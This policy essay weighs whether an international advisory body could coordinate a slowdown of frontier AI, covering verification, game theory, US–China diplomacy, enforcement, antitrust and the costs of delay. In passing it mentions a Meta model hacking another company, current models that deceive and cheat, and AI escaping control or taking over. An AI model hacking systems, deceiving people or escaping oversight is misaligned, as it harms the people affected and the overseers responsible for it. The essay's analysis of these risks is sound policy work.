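Inspectors would hold secrets that made their computers a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes it lost no sensitive information but called both incidents near-misses.

Governments have abused inspections before. In January 1999, American officials told reporters that their spies had worked undercover on UN weapons inspection teams in Iraq. China would remember this and might suspect that some of the proposed inspectors were spies.

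Nuclear scientists have worked on the same problem of checking warheads without revealing secrets. Starting in the 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts developed instruments that measured a warhead's radiation behind a barrier and showed inspectors only a green or red light. For AI, a sealed computer would rerun part of a training run and report only whether the result matched the company's declaration. Each government would suspect a computer that the other had built. The governments could build several identical computers and let each side pick some to take apart. No rival states have yet used such a system for AI.

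Military data centres would probably remain closed to inspectors. The two governments might still agree to limit the total computing capacity of each country's closed sites and let inspectors check the power supply from outside. If that limit were equivalent to 5,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 19 months, so nobody could complete one there during a six-month delay.

### How much proof does advice need?

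A body that only gives advice has to give each company and government enough confidence that the others are slowing down. Because it punishes nobody, it does not have to prove cheating to the standard of a court.

The company in the earlier example prefers to wait if the chance that its rivals will wait is above 50 percent. Suppose it puts that chance at 40 percent before any inspection, and that inspectors catch 70 percent of cheats and wrongly accuse 5 percent of honest rivals. Out of 100 such situations, the rivals are honest in 40 and get a clean report in 38 of those. They cheat in the other 60 and still get a clean report in 18. A clean report therefore raises the chance that the rivals are waiting to 38 out of 56, or about 68 percent, so the company should wait too.

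A government that fears a rival could gain a military advantage may need much more assurance. It might refuse to hold back its companies unless it was 90 percent sure its rival was complying, and inspectors would then have to catch 93 percent of cheats. Current methods might achieve this for large runs at declared sites, but probably not for secret ones.

Because the advice is voluntary, it is easier to start with weak evidence, since any company that loses confidence can resume training the next day. But a false rumour could also end the slowdown. Suppose a newspaper reports in May that the Chinese company is training a larger model in a remote province. Washington could tell American companies to resume training without proving the report true. Inspectors might prevent that if they could reach the site within a few days and publish what they found, but Beijing would need to have agreed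 to such visits before April.

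## Would governments and companies follow the advice?

Even a company that trusts the inspectors may decline to slow down. Two simple games show when a recommendation could change its decision. In each game, two companies separately choose to slow down or race, and the numbers represent how much each company values the result.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 each | 4 each |
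| One slows, the other races | 0 for the slower, 4 for the racer | 0 for the slower, 3 for the racer |
| Both race | 1 each | 2 each |

The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the earlier example of a company determined to get ahead. Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down. Advice alone does not change these payoffs.

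In the assurance game, each company does best by copying its rival. If the rival slows with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing is therefore better when *p* is above 2/3. A company that puts the chance of its rival slowing at 60 percent will race, even though it would prefer that everyone slowed. If trusted public advice raises its estimate to 70 percent, it will slow.

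The more rivals there are, the more likely each one has to be to slow. Suppose one rival that keeps racing is enough to spoil the slowdown, and the rivals decide independently. Each has to be at least 82 percent likely to slow if there are two rivals, and at least 90 percent likely if there are four. Public advice helps because every company knows the others got the same request, which makes their decisions less independent.

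A company's own promise is less useful. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in games like this one, even a company that plans to race wants its rival to slow down, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. It would therefore promise to slow down whether or not it meant to, so the rival learns nothing from the promise. A body that has seen the company's training schedule can tell the rival something new.

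The prisoner's dilemma is also less hopeless if the companies face the same choice every month and each slows only as long as the other does. Suppose a company that cheats gains 1 in the first month and loses 2 in every later month. Slowing is then worthwhile if the chance that the contest continues for another month is at least one-third. If cheating goes unnoticed for a second month, that chance has to be at least 58 percent. Advice can help by defining what counts as cheating. But a company that thinks a few months' lead could decide the race permanently will not be deterred by losses in later months.

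### Which game describes AI?

The race to build frontier AI can be seen as a prisoner's dilemma because the winner keeps most of the profit or military advantage, while everyone shares the danger. Governments may see it this way even if companies do not. Amodei wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and Chinese officials could easily believe that they must not allow their rivals to build it first.

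The case for seeing AI competition as an assurance game is that a catastrophe would hurt the winner too. The researcher Katja Grace argued in a 2023 *Time* essay that AI is not like an arms race, because the winner might be the AI itself.

The two sides disagree mainly about the size of the risk. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma above, one racing company causes expected harm worth 1.5 to everyone, itself included, and two cause harm worth 2. A company that races while its rival slows now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by slowing too. If both race, each gets −1, still better than the −1.5 for slowing alone. The added harm turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a threshold of one-half, without any law or fine. A convincing scientific finding could therefore matter more than the recommendation attached to it.

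But both companies have to believe the finding. If a Chinese company estimates the harm from racing alone at only 0.5, it still prefers to race, and an American company that knows this will race too.

Amodei describes a further incentive, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, companies gain something from being cautious. But a new testing policy is much easier to copy than a six-month delay, and Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company.

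The sacrifices companies make are better evidence than their statements of whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because a company in either game would claim to be willing to slow down if others did. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining fits the assurance game a little better, but the company gave up little by delaying.

### The United States prefers self-policing

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name that Trump prefers for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

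- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may advance. The outside auditors could still help an international body, since they would already be in place when a dangerous capability appeared. But they report to the company's directors, so the body would need a separate right to see their findings.

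The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text allows for later laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

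Trump has been firmer in opposing international rules. At the UN a week earlier, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he again opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology, but said its harmful elements needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

A body that only gave advice would regulate nobody, so Trump's words may not rule it out. But the administration has also objected to voluntary rules. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the United States federal government complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct". The administration might well see a recommendation to slow down as another such effort.

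Congress could take a different approach. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems for federal testing before release, and fine those that don't comply at least $1 million a day. The draft SAFE AI Act described earlier would go further and let a federal agency limit the growth of capabilities. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, so supporters will probably have to start again in the new Congress. The Republicans lost seats in November, but Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

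### China wants cooperation but has not promised to slow down

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. It would help countries align their development strategies, rules and technical standards, and help poorer countries benefit from AI. The proposal gave the organization no role in slowing AI development. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping again called for shared rules and standards, according to EconoTimes.

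China's public response to the calls for a slowdown has focused on dialogue. On 28 September, about two weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China welcomed talks with Washington. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. A government could pursue both goals without slowing development.

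China has reasons to be wary of a slowdown. If everyone slowed equally, the American companies would keep their lead. The United States is also restricting China's access to advanced chips, which caused new friction just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Beijing could reasonably suspect that a request to slow down was another way to hold it back. It would probably prefer a fixed limit on the most advanced systems to an equal cut in everyone's rate of progress.

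### The hotline and the dialogue

After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical, though the White House wrote "SI" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

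Neither announcement defines "incident". If Chinese agents broke into an American hospital's computers, the channel would clearly apply. In the grid example, the evaluators find a dangerous skill in March before anyone has used it, and neither government would necessarily have to report the finding. The two countries could fix this fairly easily by agreeing on a list of test results that count as incidents.

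A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Talks tied to other negotiations can also stop for unrelated reasons. The first AI dialogue took place within trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it.

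The next round was due by the end of November. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that officials were discussing AI cooperation in October as a possible result of the Shenzhen summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed on the guardrails, but China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

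One result was clearer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments can evidently agree on how to use AI, but agreeing on how fast to develop it would be much harder because each would have to give up some of its possible lead.

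### A week of speeches at the United Nations

In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) recounts how AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. On Monday 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres used a farewell address to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI. French President Emmanuel Macron and Finnish President Alexander Stubb also pressed for stronger controls.

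On Wednesday, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who leads Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. All three measures would help a body that advised a slowdown, but according to Aguirre's summary of the briefing, the executives did not ask the Council to create such a body.

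Support from Secretary-General Guterres is useful, but he leaves office at the end of the year and cannot commit governments to anything. Oweke, the former UN negotiator, told Stokel-Walker that the calls for a slowdown were unlikely to change much at the UN in the short run. Oweke also criticised the companies for urging governments to work together while barely taking part in the UN's own discussions.

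UN members also want different things. Some expect to gain more than others from fast progress, and a country with no frontier developer may care more about getting access to AI than about slowing its development. Nighat Dad, a former UN adviser on AI, said that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

### Who should host the body?

| Host | Main advantage | Main weakness | What it could do in the grid example |
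|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Nearly every country belongs | The US government opposes giving it a role | Warn grid operators everywhere |
| US-led group | Its members would make most frontier models and advanced chips | China would be outside | Ask the two American companies to wait |
| US–China arrangement | Covers nearly all frontier developers | Depends on relations between two governments | Ask all three companies to wait |
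| Network of national AI institutes | Has trained testers | Has no mandate to advise a slowdown | Repeat the evaluators' tests |

A US-led group would be the easiest to start if the US government wanted one. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands joined, it would include the main makers of advanced chips and of the machines that produce them. It could work well while American companies were far ahead. But if the Chinese company in the grid example were only a few months behind, American companies would give up most of their lead by slowing down, and China would have no reason to trust advice from a group that was also denying it chips.

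The network of institutes is the most practical place for the technical work. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched it in November 2024 and have tested models together. China was not among them, though several Chinese institutions formed their own counterpart in early 2025. A joint test by the British, Singaporean and Chinese institutes would be harder for either superpower to dismiss than a test run by its rival. But each institute belongs to a government, which could tell it to stay silent.

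Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thinks national governments should do whatever they can themselves, while the UN concentrates on problems that cross borders, such as monitoring AI incidents. On that view, the UN should not run a slowdown among three companies in two countries, but it could still tell the other 190 or so countries how those companies' models might affect their power grids.

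The US and China together look best placed to make the decision itself, because no slowdown at the frontier can last without both countries. They could appoint a small joint board and have testers from third countries supply its evidence. But the two sides can deadlock, and everyone else would live with a risk that only two governments had judged acceptable. Other countries could reduce that problem by publishing their own institutes' findings, whatever the board decided.

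### What could make companies listen?

National law is the strongest support for the body's advice because it applies to every developer in a country at once. Aguirre would require companies to hold a licence both to develop a system and to release it, and would make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. A licensing authority could treat the body's advice as a reason to suspend a licence, and the threat of prosecution would give executives a reason to take its warnings seriously. Both countries would need such laws, though, or the restrictions would apply to only one country's companies.

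Other countries can restrict access to their markets, as Aguirre also recommends. The European Union already has some of this power. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

Refusing a single model may not be enough to make a company follow the advice. Suppose, using invented figures, that an early release would earn a company $12 billion in six months if no country refused the model. If countries accounting for a third of that refused it, the company would still earn $8 billion by ignoring the advice. If those countries stopped buying all its products for a year, the company would lose $20 billion, so it would do better to wait. But the countries' own hospitals and businesses would lose tools they rely on, so the company might not believe the threat.

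Control over chip exports gives the United States some power over companies abroad, including American companies that build data centres overseas. Threatening to withhold chips works less well on China, because the United States already withholds many of the best ones. It could offer to sell China more chips in return for compliance, but these would make it easier for China to race later. China may also reject Amodei's approach of cooperating on safety while keeping export controls in place.

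Insurers can give a list legal and financial weight without any government's help. The Joint War Committee, a group of London marine insurers, lists waters it considers dangerous. Ships may still sail there, but their owners usually have to notify their insurers and pay more. An AI body's warning could work the same way. If the body warned about a model and insurers then refused to cover a power company that used it, the developer would lose that customer.

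Insurance would put less pressure on the developers themselves. Anthropic has $131 billion in hand, so it could pay for most accidents without insurance, and no insurer could cover a worldwide catastrophe. Insurance would therefore mainly discourage early sales, but a company could still use a new model privately for research.

Procurement has a similar limit. Governments could require suppliers by contract to follow the body's advice or publish their reasons for refusing. The 2025 AI Action Plan already recommends using government purchasing to influence how companies build their models, by contracting only with developers whose models are free of ideological bias. But the AI contracts that the Pentagon announced in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth at most $200 million each. Losing one would be embarrassing but would hardly change a leading company's plans.

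All these measures work better together. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of more than 1 for racing makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does. A penalty of 0.5 has no effect on its own, but adding it to another of 0.6 changes the decision. The measures would also need to begin at the same time as the advice.

### The competition-law problem

In the United States, an agreement between rivals to limit output is one of the most serious violations of competition law. A company can be fined $100 million or more, its executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses. European Union law expressly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", and China's competition law has a similar rule.

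These rules exist because companies have misused such agreements. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. They settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. To a competition lawyer, an agreement among AI companies to slow development looks uncomfortably similar.

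AI companies may not be able to defend the agreement under antitrust law by saying that it protects the public. American engineers once had a rule against competing on price, and argued that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978 because antitrust law does not let companies justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would be making much the same argument.

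Advice from an international body avoids part of the antitrust problem. If the body writes to each company separately and each decides for itself to wait, their similar behaviour alone does not prove an illegal agreement. But in an assurance game, a company needs to know that its rivals will wait, and the legal risk rises once they tell each other so. Using the body as a go-between might not protect them, because American courts have found illegal agreements among rivals that communicated only through a third party. Even published replies to the body carry some risk, because a reply such as "we will wait if our competitors do" could look like an invitation to collude.

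Governments could remove this obstacle with a narrow exemption, and the United States has made such exemptions before. A 1975 law gave oil companies a limited antitrust defence for working together on the emergency plans of the International Energy Agency, an organisation of oil-importing countries. The Defense Production Act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements among rivals when national defence requires them. The government used that power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. For any such agreement, officials must first find that no less anticompetitive approach would reasonably work, and the government must supervise the companies' meetings.

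An exemption for AI could cover only the activities and dates in a published recommendation and end when the recommendation does. Companies could then share their training schedules with the body and with each other, but not their prices, customers or wages. The law should also protect newcomers. If a fourth company in the grid example built a safe competing model in June, the other three should not be able to use their joint pause as an excuse to cut off its access to chips or cloud computing.

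## Could an advised slowdown do more harm than good?

Even if every company followed the advice, the slowdown could leave people worse off than if the body had given no advice. The most obvious harm is that useful inventions would arrive later.

### Cures that come later

Amodei wants a slowdown but takes seriously the harm it could do by delaying cures. In September he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has similar hopes for AI but draws the opposite conclusion. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that the long-term answer to risks from new science is "to accelerate scientific progress, not slow it down".

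A slowdown could cause many deaths by delaying medical treatments. About 60 million people die each year. If AI-designed treatments would eventually prevent 5 percent of those deaths, and a six-month slowdown delayed them all by six months, 1.5 million people would die whom the treatments would have saved.

This calculation assumes that a delay in frontier AI delays treatment for patients by the same amount. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) agrees with those who see clinical trials, which take years, as the real bottleneck, and supports making drug testing faster. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of the three, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that in high-stakes fields adoption trails innovation by decades. If researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test, waiting six months for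 a better model would lead to few additional deaths, though the number would be higher if that model would also shorten the trials.

A slowdown also leaves today's models in use, and it could free up chips to run them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies move computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In its example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 percent. Hospitals, for example, would get more use of existing AI but wait longer for better models.

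*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that slower, smoother progress will be faster in the end. Gene therapy offers some support. After Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a 1999 trial, American regulators suspended several other trials, and the field took years to recover.

The 1.5 million lives lost to a slowdown also have to be weighed against the danger from AI. With about 8 billion people alive, a slowdown that cut the chance of human extinction by 0.02 percentage points would save slightly more lives on average than it lost. But if AI could kill at most a million people, no reduction in that risk would make up for the delay. Much of the argument about waiting therefore depends on how bad the worst case is.

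### Losing ground to those who carry on

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg calls AI probably the most competitive industry in history and says even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. He argues that the United States could in some cases lose its lead if releases were delayed by a month, and that falling behind would almost certainly be a bigger security problem than any specific danger from AI. He accepts that taking extra time might be safer if the lead grew to more than a few months.

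Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage over China is about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, the country with more chips can run more AI researchers, so it can speed up again if it has to. One risk Parrack considers is that China might pool its chips while American companies could not.

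If China pooled its computing power in a single project, a slowdown could leave each American company with less for capabilities research than that project had. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9. If American companies spent 15 percent of theirs on capabilities research, a cap that Larsen and Dean consider, they would have 1.35 units for it in total. China, spending 64 percent as in the earlier example, would have 0.64. But if five American companies split their 1.35 units equally, each would have 0.27, less than half of what the Chinese project could use.

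Developers who are behind also depend on the leaders. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal.

The same applies to developers of open-weight models. Suppose one of them is 8 points behind on a capability index when the delay in the grid example begins, and gains 2 points a month, half from its own research and half from copying the leaders' newest models. At that rate, it would match the withheld models in August, two months before the delay ends. Without new models to copy, it would gain only 1 point a month and catch up in December. The body should ask this developer to wait as well, and end the delay if anyone publishes a comparable model, because withholding the other companies' models would no longer protect anyone.

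### Chips and ideas that pile up

During a pause, companies may keep buying chips and improving their methods, which would make capability jump when the pause ends. AI researchers call this stock of unused chips and ideas an overhang. Altman wrote in 2023 that building powerful AI sooner would probably make the transition more gradual, because there would be less of an overhang in computing power.

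If companies double the chips available for their largest training run every six months, and training efficiency improves 1.7-fold in the same period, the first run after a six-month pause could use 3.4 times as much effective compute as the last run before it. Without the pause, developers would have reached that level in smaller steps and might have noticed a new danger along the way.

The argument holds only if investment and research continue at the old rate during the pause, and developers can use everything they have saved up as soon as it ends. Both conditions are more plausible for a pause of six months than for one of several years. Companies order chips well in advance, but they will not keep buying them for models they may never be allowed to train. Researchers also often have to test new methods at large scale. Even if both conditions hold, developers only jump to where they would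 have been without the pause. The slowdown then gains no lasting time, and people have lost the chance to learn from the steps in between.

There is some evidence that progress would jump after a slowdown ended. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would produce a net delay of two or three days, which implies that the company would make up about 94 percent of the lost time. The Soviet Union also used the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 to prepare its next tests. But both pauses restricted one activity and not the research behind it. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research too, which should make the jump smaller.

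Larsen and Dean's plan would slow research while companies continued to use their chips to serve customers. When the cap on research computing ended, companies could move those chips back to research. A company that raised the share of its computing power used for research from 15 percent back to 64 percent that day would have more than four times as much for research. Raising the cap in steps would spread out the increase.

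### Warnings that backfire

Anyone who hears a warning that AI has become dangerous also learns that it has become powerful. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American bomb programme, while Germany never came close to building one. A public warning that three companies' models can take over a power grid might likewise interest every military without such a model.

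Companies would face similar pressure. Zuckerberg argues in his essay that once AI can improve itself, any lab that does not give its AI substantial computing power to do so "will inherently fall behind". If the body announced that one company's AI could improve itself, the others might hurry to reach the same point.

The leading companies are already racing and watch one another closely, so they would learn little from a warning. Governments and smaller developers would learn more. The body could leave out which company built the model and how, but a vaguer warning would be easier to ignore.

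False alarms are a separate danger because they could lead people to ignore later warnings. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics still bring this up. Research on tornadoes provides better evidence of the danger. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where more of the recent warnings had been false.

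A successful slowdown can also look like a false alarm. If grid operators finish their repairs by October and no attack follows, critics will say there was never any danger. The body could protect itself by publishing a probability with each warning. If it gives a 20 percent chance of an attack, people should expect four out of five such warnings to pass without one. It could also report how many of the weaknesses the evaluators found were real.

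### Who would hold the brake?

Zuckerberg's main objection is to concentrated power. His opinion piece in *The Wall Street Journal* proposes treating "balance of power as the foundation of safety", as quoted by Battelle (2026) in *The Valley Is Terrified of AI*. The piece was published on 28 July 2026, the day the statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, as the Chinese business site Huxiu noted in *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). He may therefore have written it before seeing the statement, but it works as a reply.

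The August essay explains the idea with a thought experiment. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Zuckerberg thinks the same is true of hacking, and that all systems would become safer if everyone had a superintelligent security expert.

In September Zuckerberg responded to Amodei's plan without naming Amodei. He wrote that each lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without first asking others to do the same (ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026)). He later rejected "some kind of industrywide coordination" (The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026)).

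Meta's record weakens the case for leaving this to each company. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that the essay came days after a Meta model had hacked another company. The lawyer example also assumes that defenders can act as fast as attackers. Grid operators need months to install a security update, while a phone can install one overnight.

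Zuckerberg proposes that companies give the government unfinished versions of their models during training, so that engineers can repair critical systems before release. This is a good idea and would shorten many delays. But if a dangerous skill appeared four months before release and the repairs took six, the company would still have to delay the release by two months.

Zuckerberg also argues that the most dangerous thing a leading lab could do is train powerful models and keep them for itself. A body that advised delaying only public releases would encourage this, so its advice should also cover how companies use their models internally. He does leave some room for acting together, writing that labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a self-improving system shows any sign of harmful behaviour. Amodei would say that the Hugging Face attack was such a sign.

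A body that can only advise has little power of its own, but governments could misuse its work. A government might cite a warning to shut out a foreign competitor, or use chip monitoring to watch its own citizens. Scher and colleagues admit that their much stronger agreement would create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course creates more. Ryan would give any such power to a body accepted as legitimate beyond a single bloc of countries.

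Leaving the pace to the companies concentrates power as well. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Amodei is very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the calls for pacing may be sincere, but that pacing would also suit the leading labs. Battelle suspects that executives on both sides are mostly fighting over who will own the customers.

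### Should resilience come first?

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They would therefore put more effort into reforming institutions and building resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and failures. They think critics who rely mainly on slowing AI make the same mistake as many AI executives by assuming that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

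They also question how close AI is to improving itself. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that frontier agents wrote. If that result is typical, an early slowdown would use up political goodwill on a danger that is still some way off. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is some evidence that the danger may be closer, but it covers only well-specified tasks.

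In the grid example, resilience and delay depend on each other. Operators may need the delay to finish repairs in time, but if they repair nothing, it only moves the attack to October. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", so they differ from Amodei mainly over priorities. Their approach makes most sense for dangers such as hacking, where defenders can fix the weak points. It is less useful against an AI system that has escaped human control, because nobody knows which weak points it would use.

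### Is advice too weak to be worth having?

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". If they are right, an advisory body could not tell when it was safe to resume, and its approval would give people false reassurance. They also argue that without worldwide enforcement, even a deal between the United States and China would fail, probably within a couple of years, when the next developer caught up. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, also wants global restrictions on developing powerful AI and considers limits on deployment insufficient.

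An advisory body could also take the place of stronger measures, because governments could cite their membership in response to demands for a treaty. The founding agreement could make this harder by requiring members to open talks on binding limits if companies ignored, say, two recommendations in a row.

The best reply to calls for a ban instead is that governments will not sign one today, and advice can start without one. Larsen and Dean would use a slowdown to gain time to put a more durable international agreement in place. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and they think that delay alone is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover.

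### What would the extra time be for?

Amodei would use the time gained from a slowdown mainly for alignment research. He writes that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models can deceive and cheat, which gives researchers real failures to study.

But researchers may learn even more from later models. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, thinks a global pause offers the best chance of survival. If that proves impossible, he wants careful companies to save their lead and use it at the last moment, when they can study AI that is close to superintelligence. Suppose a month of research then is worth four months now. Saving the time is better only if the companies have more than a one-in-four chance of still being able to stop at that point. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects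 Anthropic to have less than a month of lead left by then. A slowdown that every leading developer joins avoids much of this problem, because no company uses up its lead by waiting.

The lessons may also not carry over to more capable systems. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough even if AI helped with the safety research.

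Companies might also spend none of the extra time on safety. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of a company's computing power that goes to research that does not advance capabilities, including safety research, rises from 4 percent to 11 percent. One year at 11 percent provides as much computing power for this work as two years and nine months at 4 percent. The body should therefore ask companies to move chips to safety research as well as to wait, and embedded evaluators could check that they did.
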